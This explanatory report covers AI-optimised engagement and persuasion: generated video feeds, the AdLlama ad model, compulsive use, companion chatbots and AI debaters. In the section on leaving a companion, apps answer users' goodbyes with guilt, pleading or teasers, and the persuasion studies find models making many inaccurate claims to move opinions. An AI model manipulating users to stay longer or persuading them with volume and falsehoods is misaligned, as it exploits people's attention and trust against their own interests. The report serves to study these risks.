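In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that generated video would hold attention far better than anything on TikTok (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*). A platform like TikTok has to wait for people to make videos, which is slow and expensive, and then work out which to show to whom. Creators learn what audiences like, and the ranking algorithm learns who likes what. Karpathy considers this combination a "very, very poor optimizer", even though people already find TikTok hard to put down.

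Karpathy points out that generating a video with a neural network is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change to the network's parameters would change the video. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, uses such calculations to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that improves a chosen score. The score could be engagement, clicks on advertisements or even the dilation of the viewer's pupils. He adds that rewriting the prompts without changing the network might already be powerful enough.

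A recommender can only show Maria videos that already exist. A generator can make one for her, such as a calm two-minute video about a break-in on her own road, narrated in a voice like her sister's. If she leaves after a minute, it can make another with a shorter opening.

But having more videos to choose from wouldn't help much alone. If the appeal of videos to Maria followed a bell curve, the best of 1,000 chosen at random would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The large platforms already have enormous numbers of videos, so most of the gain would have to come from steering, in which the system keeps whatever worked in the last video and changes the rest.

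The Algorithmic Bridge goes further than Karpathy, predicting that platforms could push viewing from three hours a day to twelve and that a dedicated network could make something 10 or 100 times more addictive. It offers no measurements to support these figures, and it is unclear what "100 times more addictive" would mean. Karpathy's claim about the strength of the new optimiser is also a prediction.

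### The missing gradient

Karpathy's argument also has a gap in the middle. Write $\phi$ for the parameters of the video model, $v$ for the video and $R$ for Maria's engagement with it. To improve the parameters by gradient descent, the system needs

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial v} \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial \phi}$$

A neural network provides only the second factor. The first is how Maria's attention would change if each pixel of the video were slightly different. No one can calculate that, because she isn't a differentiable function and either watches the video or doesn't.

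One way round this is to train a second network to predict her response and use its gradient in place of hers. The other is the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which needs no gradient from Maria at all. The system estimates how to adjust $\phi$ from the engagement that its videos get:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(v)\big]$$

where $\pi_\phi(v)$ is the probability that the model makes video $v$. This is correct on average but very noisy. It can take an enormous number of responses to tune a large model this way, and Maria supplies 180 an evening. In practice a company would probably train a predictor on the responses of millions of people, optimise videos against the predictor, and use her own responses to correct it.

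Optimisation makes a predictor's errors worse, because it favours videos that the predictor overrates. Suppose 1,000 candidate videos would all hold Maria's attention equally well, with a true score of 0.5, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The system picks the video with the highest predicted score, which is the one the predictor overrates most. Its predicted score will be around 0.82, but its true score is still 0.5. With gradient descent the error can be much larger, because the system can move toward videos unlike any that the predictor learned from. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues in the previous section, an error of this sort in the estimated preferences made a harmful feed look moderately good.

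The feedback loop still corrects some of these mistakes, because Maria eventually sees the video and the system records what she does. Part of Karpathy's argument holds, because a system can optimise generated video directly for predicted engagement. How well this works depends on how accurate the predictions are and how often the system corrects them using real viewers' behaviour.

### Ad text trained on clicks

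Meta has measured a version of this with text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Advertisers on Facebook had long tried out several texts for an ad while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. The researchers took pairs of texts from records of these trials and noted which had the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click. They then trained a reward model, a predictor of the kind just described, to give that text the higher score.

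After that they trained AdLlama by reinforcement learning to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\, \text{length}(y)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original text, $y$ is the new version and $r$ is the predicted score. The KL term measures how far the model's writing has moved from that of the model it started as, so it discourages AdLlama from wandering into text that the predictor knows nothing about. The researchers added the last term because the model had tended to write ads that were too long. They also found that a predictor trained on the click rates themselves, one text at a time, was worse at telling which of two similar texts would do better.

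The test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. Meta gave some of them AdLlama and others a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. People clicked on about 3.3 per cent of ad views in the AdLlama group and 3.1 per cent in the other, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from under 1 per cent to about 13. Advertisers with AdLlama also used more of the versions they were offered (19.9 on average against 16.8), which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that they liked them better.

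So a company can train a generator on what people do rather than on what they say they prefer, and get more of the behaviour it trained for. But the experiment was quite different from Maria's feed. AdLlama had no information about who would read the ad, and its reward was an average over thousands of people, so it wasn't fitting content to one person. It learned from a fixed set of old results, and Jiang and colleagues mention exploration only as something a later system could do. Advertisers also chose which versions to run. AdLlama was trained on clicks, and a click doesn't show that an ad changed someone's mind or even led to a sale. Advertisers want sales, but those were too rare to train on.

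### Images made for neurons

In 2019 two groups of neuroscientists did something closer to what Karpathy describes, but they optimised images for single neurons instead of viewers. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo, in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a neural network that predicts how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. They used the network's gradient to make images intended to activate chosen neurons as strongly as possible, then showed the images to the monkeys. On average the neurons responded about 40 per cent more strongly than they did to natural images.

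In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons*, Carlos Ponce, Will Xiao and colleagues used trial and error to find images that made a neuron fire strongly. A generative network made a set of images, electrodes recorded how strongly the neuron responded to each, and an algorithm modelled on natural selection used the most effective ones to produce the next set. After many rounds, the images typically made the neuron fire more strongly than the natural pictures the researchers compared them with.

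Both ways of working around the missing gradient succeeded. The results also support the idea that new content can do better than the best existing item, since no photograph in the comparison did as well as an image made for the purpose.

The neuron experiments are very weak evidence about behaviour. A neuron firing strongly at a strange patchwork of curves isn't evidence that the monkey likes the image, wants to see it again or would give anything up for it. Choosing to watch another video involves many neurons with conflicting responses, as well as memory, mood, boredom and the alternatives available that evening. The researchers also had a much better signal than any feed has, because an electrode immediately measures the exact quantity to be maximised, while watch time is a crude proxy for what is going on in Maria's head.

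### How much does tailoring add?

It helps to split the effect of message $m$ on person $i$ into two parts:

$$\text{effect}_{im} = a_m + b_{im}$$

Here $a_m$ is how well the message works on average, and $b_{im}$ is how much better or worse it works on this person. AdLlama improved $a_m$. Tailoring can gain only from the part of $b_{im}$ that the system can predict. If nearly everyone finds the same argument convincing, $b_{im}$ is small, and even a perfect profile of Maria would barely help the system choose an argument.

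Estimates of this gain vary between experiments. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT tailor messages to psychological profiles, including personality traits and political ideology. The messages covered topics including consumer products and climate action. Across studies with 1,788 participants in total, people found messages that matched their profile more persuasive.

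In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties.

By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that tailoring had only a small effect, and a later experiment led by Hannah Rose Kirk found no detectable effect of personalisation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compare Matz's findings with Hackenburg's and suggest that they conflict partly because the studies defined personalisation differently and carried it out in different ways.

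That seems likely, and other differences in design could matter too. A tailored message will look better next to one written for a different sort of person than next to the best general message, but only the second comparison isolates the value of the personal data. Salvi's figure of 64 per cent comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal facts with humans who had none. It can't be read as the effect of tailoring, because it also reflects GPT-4's general skill at debating.

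The outcome being measured also matters. Matz and colleagues relied largely on people's own judgements of the messages, and someone can call a message persuasive without changing her mind. Opinions about a phone may also be easier to change than opinions about abortion. Results from a system that has only someone's age and party from a form are weak evidence of what a system could do with a year's record of her pauses.

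Few experiments of this kind run the loop for long. Most give the model a profile, let it write or talk once or a few times, and stop. If the first approach fails, the model has no chance to try thirty others over the following month. These studies therefore measure only the start of the loop, and later rounds might add a great deal or almost nothing.

Companies run the loop for long periods, but they publish little that would isolate the value of tailoring. In its third-quarter results for 2026, Meta said that its ad models and "AI-driven user understanding" had contributed to an 8.3 per cent increase in ad clicks on Facebook, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*. In an early pilot on Instagram, using language models to understand users' preferences raised one kind of conversion (actions in an app after an ad) by 1 per cent. Meta made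 these claims to investors without giving the details of any experiment. The 1 per cent gain also came on top of Instagram's existing tailoring, so it doesn't measure the value of tailoring as a whole.

People probably differ much more in what they enjoy watching than in which arguments convince them. If so, tailoring would help more with keeping Maria watching than with winning her vote. It could then affect her vote mostly indirectly, since someone who watches for an hour every night gives the system far more chances to influence them than someone who watches for five minutes.

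### Generated feeds in 2026

OpenAI and Meta each launched a feed of AI-generated video in late September 2025. Meta's feed, Vibes, was inside the Meta AI app. OpenAI's was the Sora app, which Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes as an attempt to win the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that goes to short videos elsewhere.

People downloaded Sora more than a million times in about a week and a half, faster than ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026). Downloads peaked at 3.3 million in November and fell to 1.1 million by February, according to estimates by the analytics firm Appfigures cited in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. In-app purchases brought in about $2.1 million over the app's life. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product was no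 longer available from 26 April, according to a notice added to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

OpenAI closed Sora for reasons that had little to do with how addictive the app was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that the closure would free up resources for new models. MacRumors also suggests that the app lost some of its audience when OpenAI limited videos of celebrities after complaints. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said he got "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, and scrolled for three hours one Saturday. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that OpenAI intended to bring Sora back.

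Vibes lasted longer but was small by Meta's standards. It had 2 million daily users within months of its launch, according to internal data obtained by Business Insider and cited by Molla in Sherwood News. Meta's apps together had 3.5 billion, so fewer than one in a thousand of those people used Vibes on a given day. Similarweb estimated that Sora had about 673,000 daily users in November 2025.

By February 2026 Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app, first in Brazil and Mexico, and told reporters that early use had been strong. Kumari (2026) notes in *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* that Meta gave no exact usage figures. Meta said people had made three times as much content with its AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today's *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App* points out that this is a little misleading, since Vibes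 didn't exist a year earlier.

These numbers are weak evidence about Karpathy's prediction, because neither app did what he described. On Sora and Vibes, users typed prompts or remixed existing clips, and a recommender system showed the results to other users. A feed like Maria's instead makes each video for one viewer and learns from her response. The apps do show that AI generation alone doesn't make video irresistible.

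Cost may explain part of the difference. When a person films a video, the platform can show it to millions of people at almost no extra expense. If a video is made only for Maria, the platform has to recover the whole cost from her viewing. OpenAI decided it had better uses for its computers even when many people could watch the same clip. Text costs much less to generate, so a chatbot can already write for one person at a time.

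## Why some content is hard to stop using

Maria watches an hour of videos every evening. She may enjoy them more than anything else she could be doing then, or she may keep watching long after they have stopped giving her much pleasure and go to bed wishing she had put the phone down at nine. The second pattern is compulsive use, meaning continued use that the person, on reflection, would rather reduce. A feed rewarded for watch time gets the same reward in both cases.

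### Wanting and liking

Wanting is the drive to seek an experience, and liking is the pleasure it gives. They usually go together. But in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), a review of a theory they first published in 1993, Robinson and Berridge argue that people with a drug addiction can want the drug more than they like it.

Most researchers once believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and others tested this on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human babies do. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate or drank on their own, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats went after food more eagerly without showing any more pleasure in it.

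According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people more reactive, and the change can last for months or years. A cue, such as a place where they used to take the drug, then sets off a burst of wanting, even if they no longer expect to enjoy the drug much. They may not notice the wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel and another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often.

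It isn't clear how much of this carries over to videos. Drugs act directly on the dopamine system, whereas videos can only affect it through the eyes and ears. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review of the brain science, treats wanting something without liking it as a departure from the norm that often involves artificial interference with dopamine. Even drugs don't have this effect on everyone. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted.

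### Surprise, cues and habit

Ordinary learning can also make content hard to leave, and it needs no damage to the brain. In a standard model, a person attaches a predicted value $V$ to a cue, such as the sound of a notification, and corrects it after each reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the reward is better than expected, and $\alpha$ sets how fast she learns. If a pleasant message worth 1 always follows the sound, $V$ climbs to 1 and the message stops being surprising. The sound is still surprising, because nothing predicts it. This fits the finding, described by Robinson and Berridge, that dopamine neurons often respond more strongly to a cue than to the reward it predicts.

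An unpredictable reward never becomes fully expected. Suppose one video in five delights Maria ($r = 1$) and the rest don't interest her ($r = 0$). Her prediction settles near 0.2, so a good video gives an error of 0.8 and a dull one an error of −0.2. These errors cancel out on average, so surprise alone doesn't explain why she stays. Part of the reason is that she can't tell when the good videos have run out. If every video had been good, two dull ones in a row would be a sign that they had. But when only one in five is good, ten dull ones in a row would still happen about 11 per cent of the time ($0.8^{10}$), and trying the next video takes only a few seconds. Slot machines work in much the same way.

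The comparison with slot machines is popular, but good evidence for it from real platforms is hard to find. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, called the existing evidence scant and tested the idea on more than a million posts. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* cites earlier findings that people who get more likes on their recent posts write more posts the next day. Reward learning would produce that pattern, but so would an event such as having a baby, which brings in likes and gives the parents more to post about. These studies also concern posting, so they may not apply to someone like Maria, who only watches.

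With enough repetition, a cue can trigger the behaviour before the person has thought about whether to do it. Maria finishes the washing-up, sits down in her usual chair and picks up her phone without deciding to. Autoplay and infinite scroll (a page that never ends) then remove the pauses when she might have asked herself whether to continue.

### Is it addiction?

In psychiatry, addiction is a diagnosis. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, recognises one addiction that involves no drug, gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization's classification adds gaming disorder. Neither includes social media addiction. Its definition remains contested across disciplines, as *Digital addiction*, a briefing by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), acknowledges.

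The case for calling heavy social media use an addiction is that it can resemble gambling disorder. People with gambling disorder keep gambling despite harmful consequences and have trouble controlling themselves, and some heavy users of social media would say the same about their own use. Gambling disorder also shows that addiction doesn't require a drug. But questionnaires modelled on addiction scales can count a lot of normal behaviour as signs of addiction. In a survey by Allcott and colleagues, 84 per cent of participants often or always experienced at least one component of "moderate addiction", and 41 per cent at least one component of a more severe kind. The questions covered behaviour such as checking the phone on waking and using it to relax before sleep. Most participants thought their smartphones made their lives better.

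A diagnosis of addiction needs evidence of harm and impaired control in a particular person. Economists use a looser definition with two parts that they can measure in a whole population: habit formation, where using something more now leads to using it more later, and a self-control problem, where someone intends to cut down and then doesn't. Content in the manipulation scenario only has to be addictive in the economists' sense, since a system could influence Maria through an hour of use a day that she half regrets, without making her ill.

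### Paying people to stop

Allcott and colleagues measured both parts in 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app on their Android phones that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

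To test for self-control problems, researchers gave some participants a tool that let them set a daily time limit for each app and blocked the app once they reached it. The tool was optional, but 89 per cent used it, and average use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who trusted themselves to stop would have little reason to pay for software that blocks their apps.

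The two parts make each other worse. Suppose temptation alone adds $t = 15$ minutes a day to what a person would have chosen in advance, and each extra minute today adds $h = 0.25$ minutes tomorrow. Her daily excess $x$ settles where

$$x = t + hx, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{t}{1-h} = 20 \text{ minutes}$$

Allcott and colleagues fitted a more detailed economic model to their results and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, caused 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. If Maria were average, she would regret about 19 minutes of her hour and would have chosen the other 41 in advance. But the estimate varied widely between participants, from under 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them to over 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

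The paper that first reported the experiment, also by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, adds that people paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. They kept underestimating how much they would use the apps.

When they cut down, participants reported less compulsive behaviour and better concentration, but neither the payments nor the limits significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. An overall index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations with the payments and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 with the limits. Two other trials, in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for four or five weeks, found gains of 0.09 and about 0.05. These trials were short, and might not show the effect of missing an activity such as a weekly choir for several years.

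The experiment also predates the spread of short videos, which could make its figure of 31 per cent wrong for a feed like Maria's, probably too low. Its participants volunteered for a study of phone use, which could have pushed the figure either way. When Allcott and colleagues reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimate went up. The limits might have worked less well without the guided survey that helped participants choose them.

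A gentler remedy is friction, which slows use a little without forbidding it. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, some participants who reached their limit could extend it immediately, while others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait should be enough, because people are then deciding about slightly later use, which doesn't tempt them yet. The built-in tools on Apple and Google phones mostly let people override a limit immediately. Allcott and colleagues consider the right amount of friction an open question.

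### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tried to measure wanting and liking separately in people who talk to an AI. They ran two trials with 3,534 British adults in total.

They used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, and varied how hard it tried to befriend people. As a language model works, it represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained one more list, a steering vector $v$, and added it to the model's internal state $h$ at one layer:

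$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

A positive $\lambda$ made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim experiences of its own and take an interest in the user, while a negative $\lambda$ made it cold and formal. Each participant talked to one of five versions, with $\lambda$ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working even when a simulated user asked the model to change its manner.

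In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned half of them to emotional and personal topics and the other half to debates about British policy. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

At first, people rated the friendly versions (those with a positive $\lambda$) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people liked the friendly versions less than they had at first and the cold ones more. The study measured wanting by separation distress, which is how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over. It averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions and rose by about 2 points a week across all the versions, slightly faster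 with the friendly ones.

The evidence for the rise in distress is weaker than it sounds. Distress grew more with friendly versions, but the difference only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.045$). Most of the overall rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and people can be sadder about a final goodbye than a weekly one even if they haven't become dependent.

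At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues also told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish straight away. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44 per cent did it. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, although the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to friendly versions than to cold ones, partly because a surprising number said goodbye to the coldest version. But people who had used the friendly versions reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points.

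The version with a friendliness level of 0.5 had the strongest effects on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship, and people liked the version at 1 less. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for friendliness. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, fairly near the level with the strongest effects.

The friendly versions had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being after four weeks. They improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. Participants who had discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who had argued about policy.

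Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. For 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which the paper describes as a signal of dependency. That figure is hard to interpret because wanting rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so if the two were unrelated, about 28 per cent would show the pattern by chance. In most people, liking and wanting rose or fell together. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed their feelings, it was one more for every 11.

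The trial shows that some people can stay attached to a chatbot after it loses some of its appeal. It does not show whether they would use it compulsively, for example by staying up until two in the morning to talk to it, because participants were paid to attend scheduled sessions.

### Leaving a companion

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied the moment when people try to leave a chatbot. In three sets of real conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent contained a farewell, so an app often has a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

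The researchers then tested six companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. In five of the apps, an average of 37 per cent of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, with Replika and Character.ai in between. The sixth app, a well-being app called Flourish, never used such pressure, so companions don't have to behave this way. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies designed these replies or whether they came from training on users' behaviour.

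In an experiment, 1,161 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either a neutral reply or one modelled on replies from companion apps. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Other participants later read similar exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
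|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

Hinting at one more thing kept people in the conversation longest by making them curious, though they didn't enjoy the conversation more. In a follow-up experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it seems to work without much of a relationship. However, participants didn't choose when to leave, because the study told them to say goodbye. Staying an extra minute and a half is also far from addiction.

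Existing AI companions may prolong a conversation even before the user says goodbye. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man said he had felt a bit down, talked about it and felt better. His companion then asked him to describe the feeling of relief.

### Could content become far more compelling?

Two of these findings suggest a natural limit. People get used to what they enjoy, and they recoil from too much of it. A system that only made everything more intense would run into both problems, but a capable system could adjust to them.

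Variety is the obvious answer to habituation. Suppose a topic starts with an appeal of 1, each viewing cuts its current appeal by a tenth, and each video on something else restores a twentieth of what it has lost. If a feed rotates evenly through $n$ topics, the appeal of each one when it comes round again settles at

$$A = \frac{1 - q}{1 - 0.9q}, \qquad q = 0.95^{\,n-1}$$

With two topics, $A$ is about 0.34. It rises to 0.85 with ten topics and 0.97 with thirty. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. Variety restores most of the content's original appeal but can't raise it above that level.

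In Kirk's trial, people could choose from 25 topics and still tired of the friendly manner, so a system might have to vary much more than its subject matter. For example, it could be warm on Monday and businesslike for the rest of the week. It could also adjust how friendly it is for each person. People responded most at a friendliness level of 0.5 on average, but some might respond most at 0.2 or at 1. But giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging people found it, so knowing more about someone doesn't necessarily make a system more engaging.

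Backlash may be even easier to avoid. In the companion experiment, pleading and grabbing made people want to quit the app, but hinting at one more thing did not. People who read the hint still rated it more manipulative than a neutral reply. A system that optimised only for the next few minutes would choose the hint. A system that optimised over a longer period would have a further reason to choose it, because it would lose reward if the user left for good. So backlash pushes a good optimiser toward tactics that people don't mind, which are also less likely to prompt complaints.

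Nobody knows how much stronger this would make content. No one has published a trial of a system that varies its content and intensity for each person over months. Any system would still face some limits. Maria has to sleep and go to work, and her friends might notice if she stopped answering the phone. The theory of sensitised wanting describes a change that drugs cause in vulnerable people, and no experiment described here shows a video causing it. But gambling seriously harms some people with fairly crude methods, and a system that generates a feed could try a much wider range of experiences than a casino can. It seems more plausible that content would become moderately harder to stop using for most people, and much harder for a susceptible minority, than that nobody could resist it.

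People stay on a social media platform partly because their friends are there, even if everyone would prefer to use it less, according to Allcott and colleagues. They suggest that AI-generated content may weaken this effect. Maria's feed is made only for her, so she could stop watching her videos without losing touch with anybody. She might find it harder to give up a companion that she thinks of as a friend.

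### The law on addictive design

European regulators have taken the strongest action against the design of feeds. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its recommender system. In the Commission's view, endless new content could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

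The Commission said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. According to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026), the Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll, adding breaks at night and changing the recommender. If it confirms the findings, it could fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Preliminary findings about the protection of minors followed in July.

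On 6 November the Commission added another preliminary finding, about the order in which TikTok shows videos. It is concerned that the For You feed repeats similar videos based on what a user has watched, and can lead people through harmful sequences about sadness, isolation or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission considers that TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it.

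American law has developed mainly through the courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, K.G.M. v. Meta, was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. The verdict doesn't settle the medical question of whether social media addiction is a disorder. New York has also passed a law, the SAFE for Kids Act, which prohibits platforms from showing algorithmic feeds to under-18s without a parent's consent. Australia bans under-16s from the major platforms.

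Courts and regulators still have to distinguish features that people would rather not have from those they enjoy. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature makes people want to allow themselves more or less use in future. That test would suit infinite scroll, which a company can switch off for a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. The test would be much harder to apply to a system that writes something different for everyone, because there may be no single feature to remove. The November finding comes closer to Maria's situation, since it concerns the effect of a sequence of videos even when no single video in it would worry anyone.

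## From attention to changed beliefs and actions

Many people watch football for hours without changing their minds about anything but football. To steer Maria, her feed must use some of her viewing time to push her towards a particular belief or action, and the effect must last until she votes or decides whether to walk to choir.

It could do this by argument, giving her reasons to worry about burglary, or by selection, showing her real break-ins but never mentioning that burglaries in her town fell last year. It could repeat the same point for months, or make a view look popular by surrounding her with invented neighbours who share it. A companion she had come to trust could simply give her its opinion. The feed could also displace people who would have disagreed, by taking up the time she used to spend with them. Researchers have tested argument on tens of thousands of people but have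 hardly tested trust or displacement.

### Argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. On average, the models moved people 9.4 points relative to a control group without such a conversation. Talking to GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

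Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Developers' later changes to a model mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a reward model, much as Meta did for AdLlama, but theirs predicted how far each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, it picked the reply it rated most persuasive from at least 12. This raised Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer.

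The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was free to use any method. The model did worse than that 8.3 when told to use either of two techniques from psychology: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, or deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Personal data about the participant added only 0.4 points on average.

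Gains in persuasion tended to come with losses in accuracy. Another model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that an AI with all the most persuasive features would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had started out opposed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate. People don't seem to have been persuaded by the false claims themselves, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

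Kobi Hackenburg also led a set of experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The experts included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of whom were world champions. The best performers in each group of experts could win up to £1,000.

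| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week with the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with access to the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

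The coaching tool showed debaters what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Leaving out the canvassers, none of the 275 people in the first four rows and the last row had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly that length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points (95 per cent interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how much opinions changed, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People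 who heard more false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

It is unclear whether persuading people this way counts as manipulation. More claims may give people more reasons, or make them more likely to see one that convinces them. But people may also take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case without examining the claims, which would bypass their reasoning. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell from their data which of these happened.

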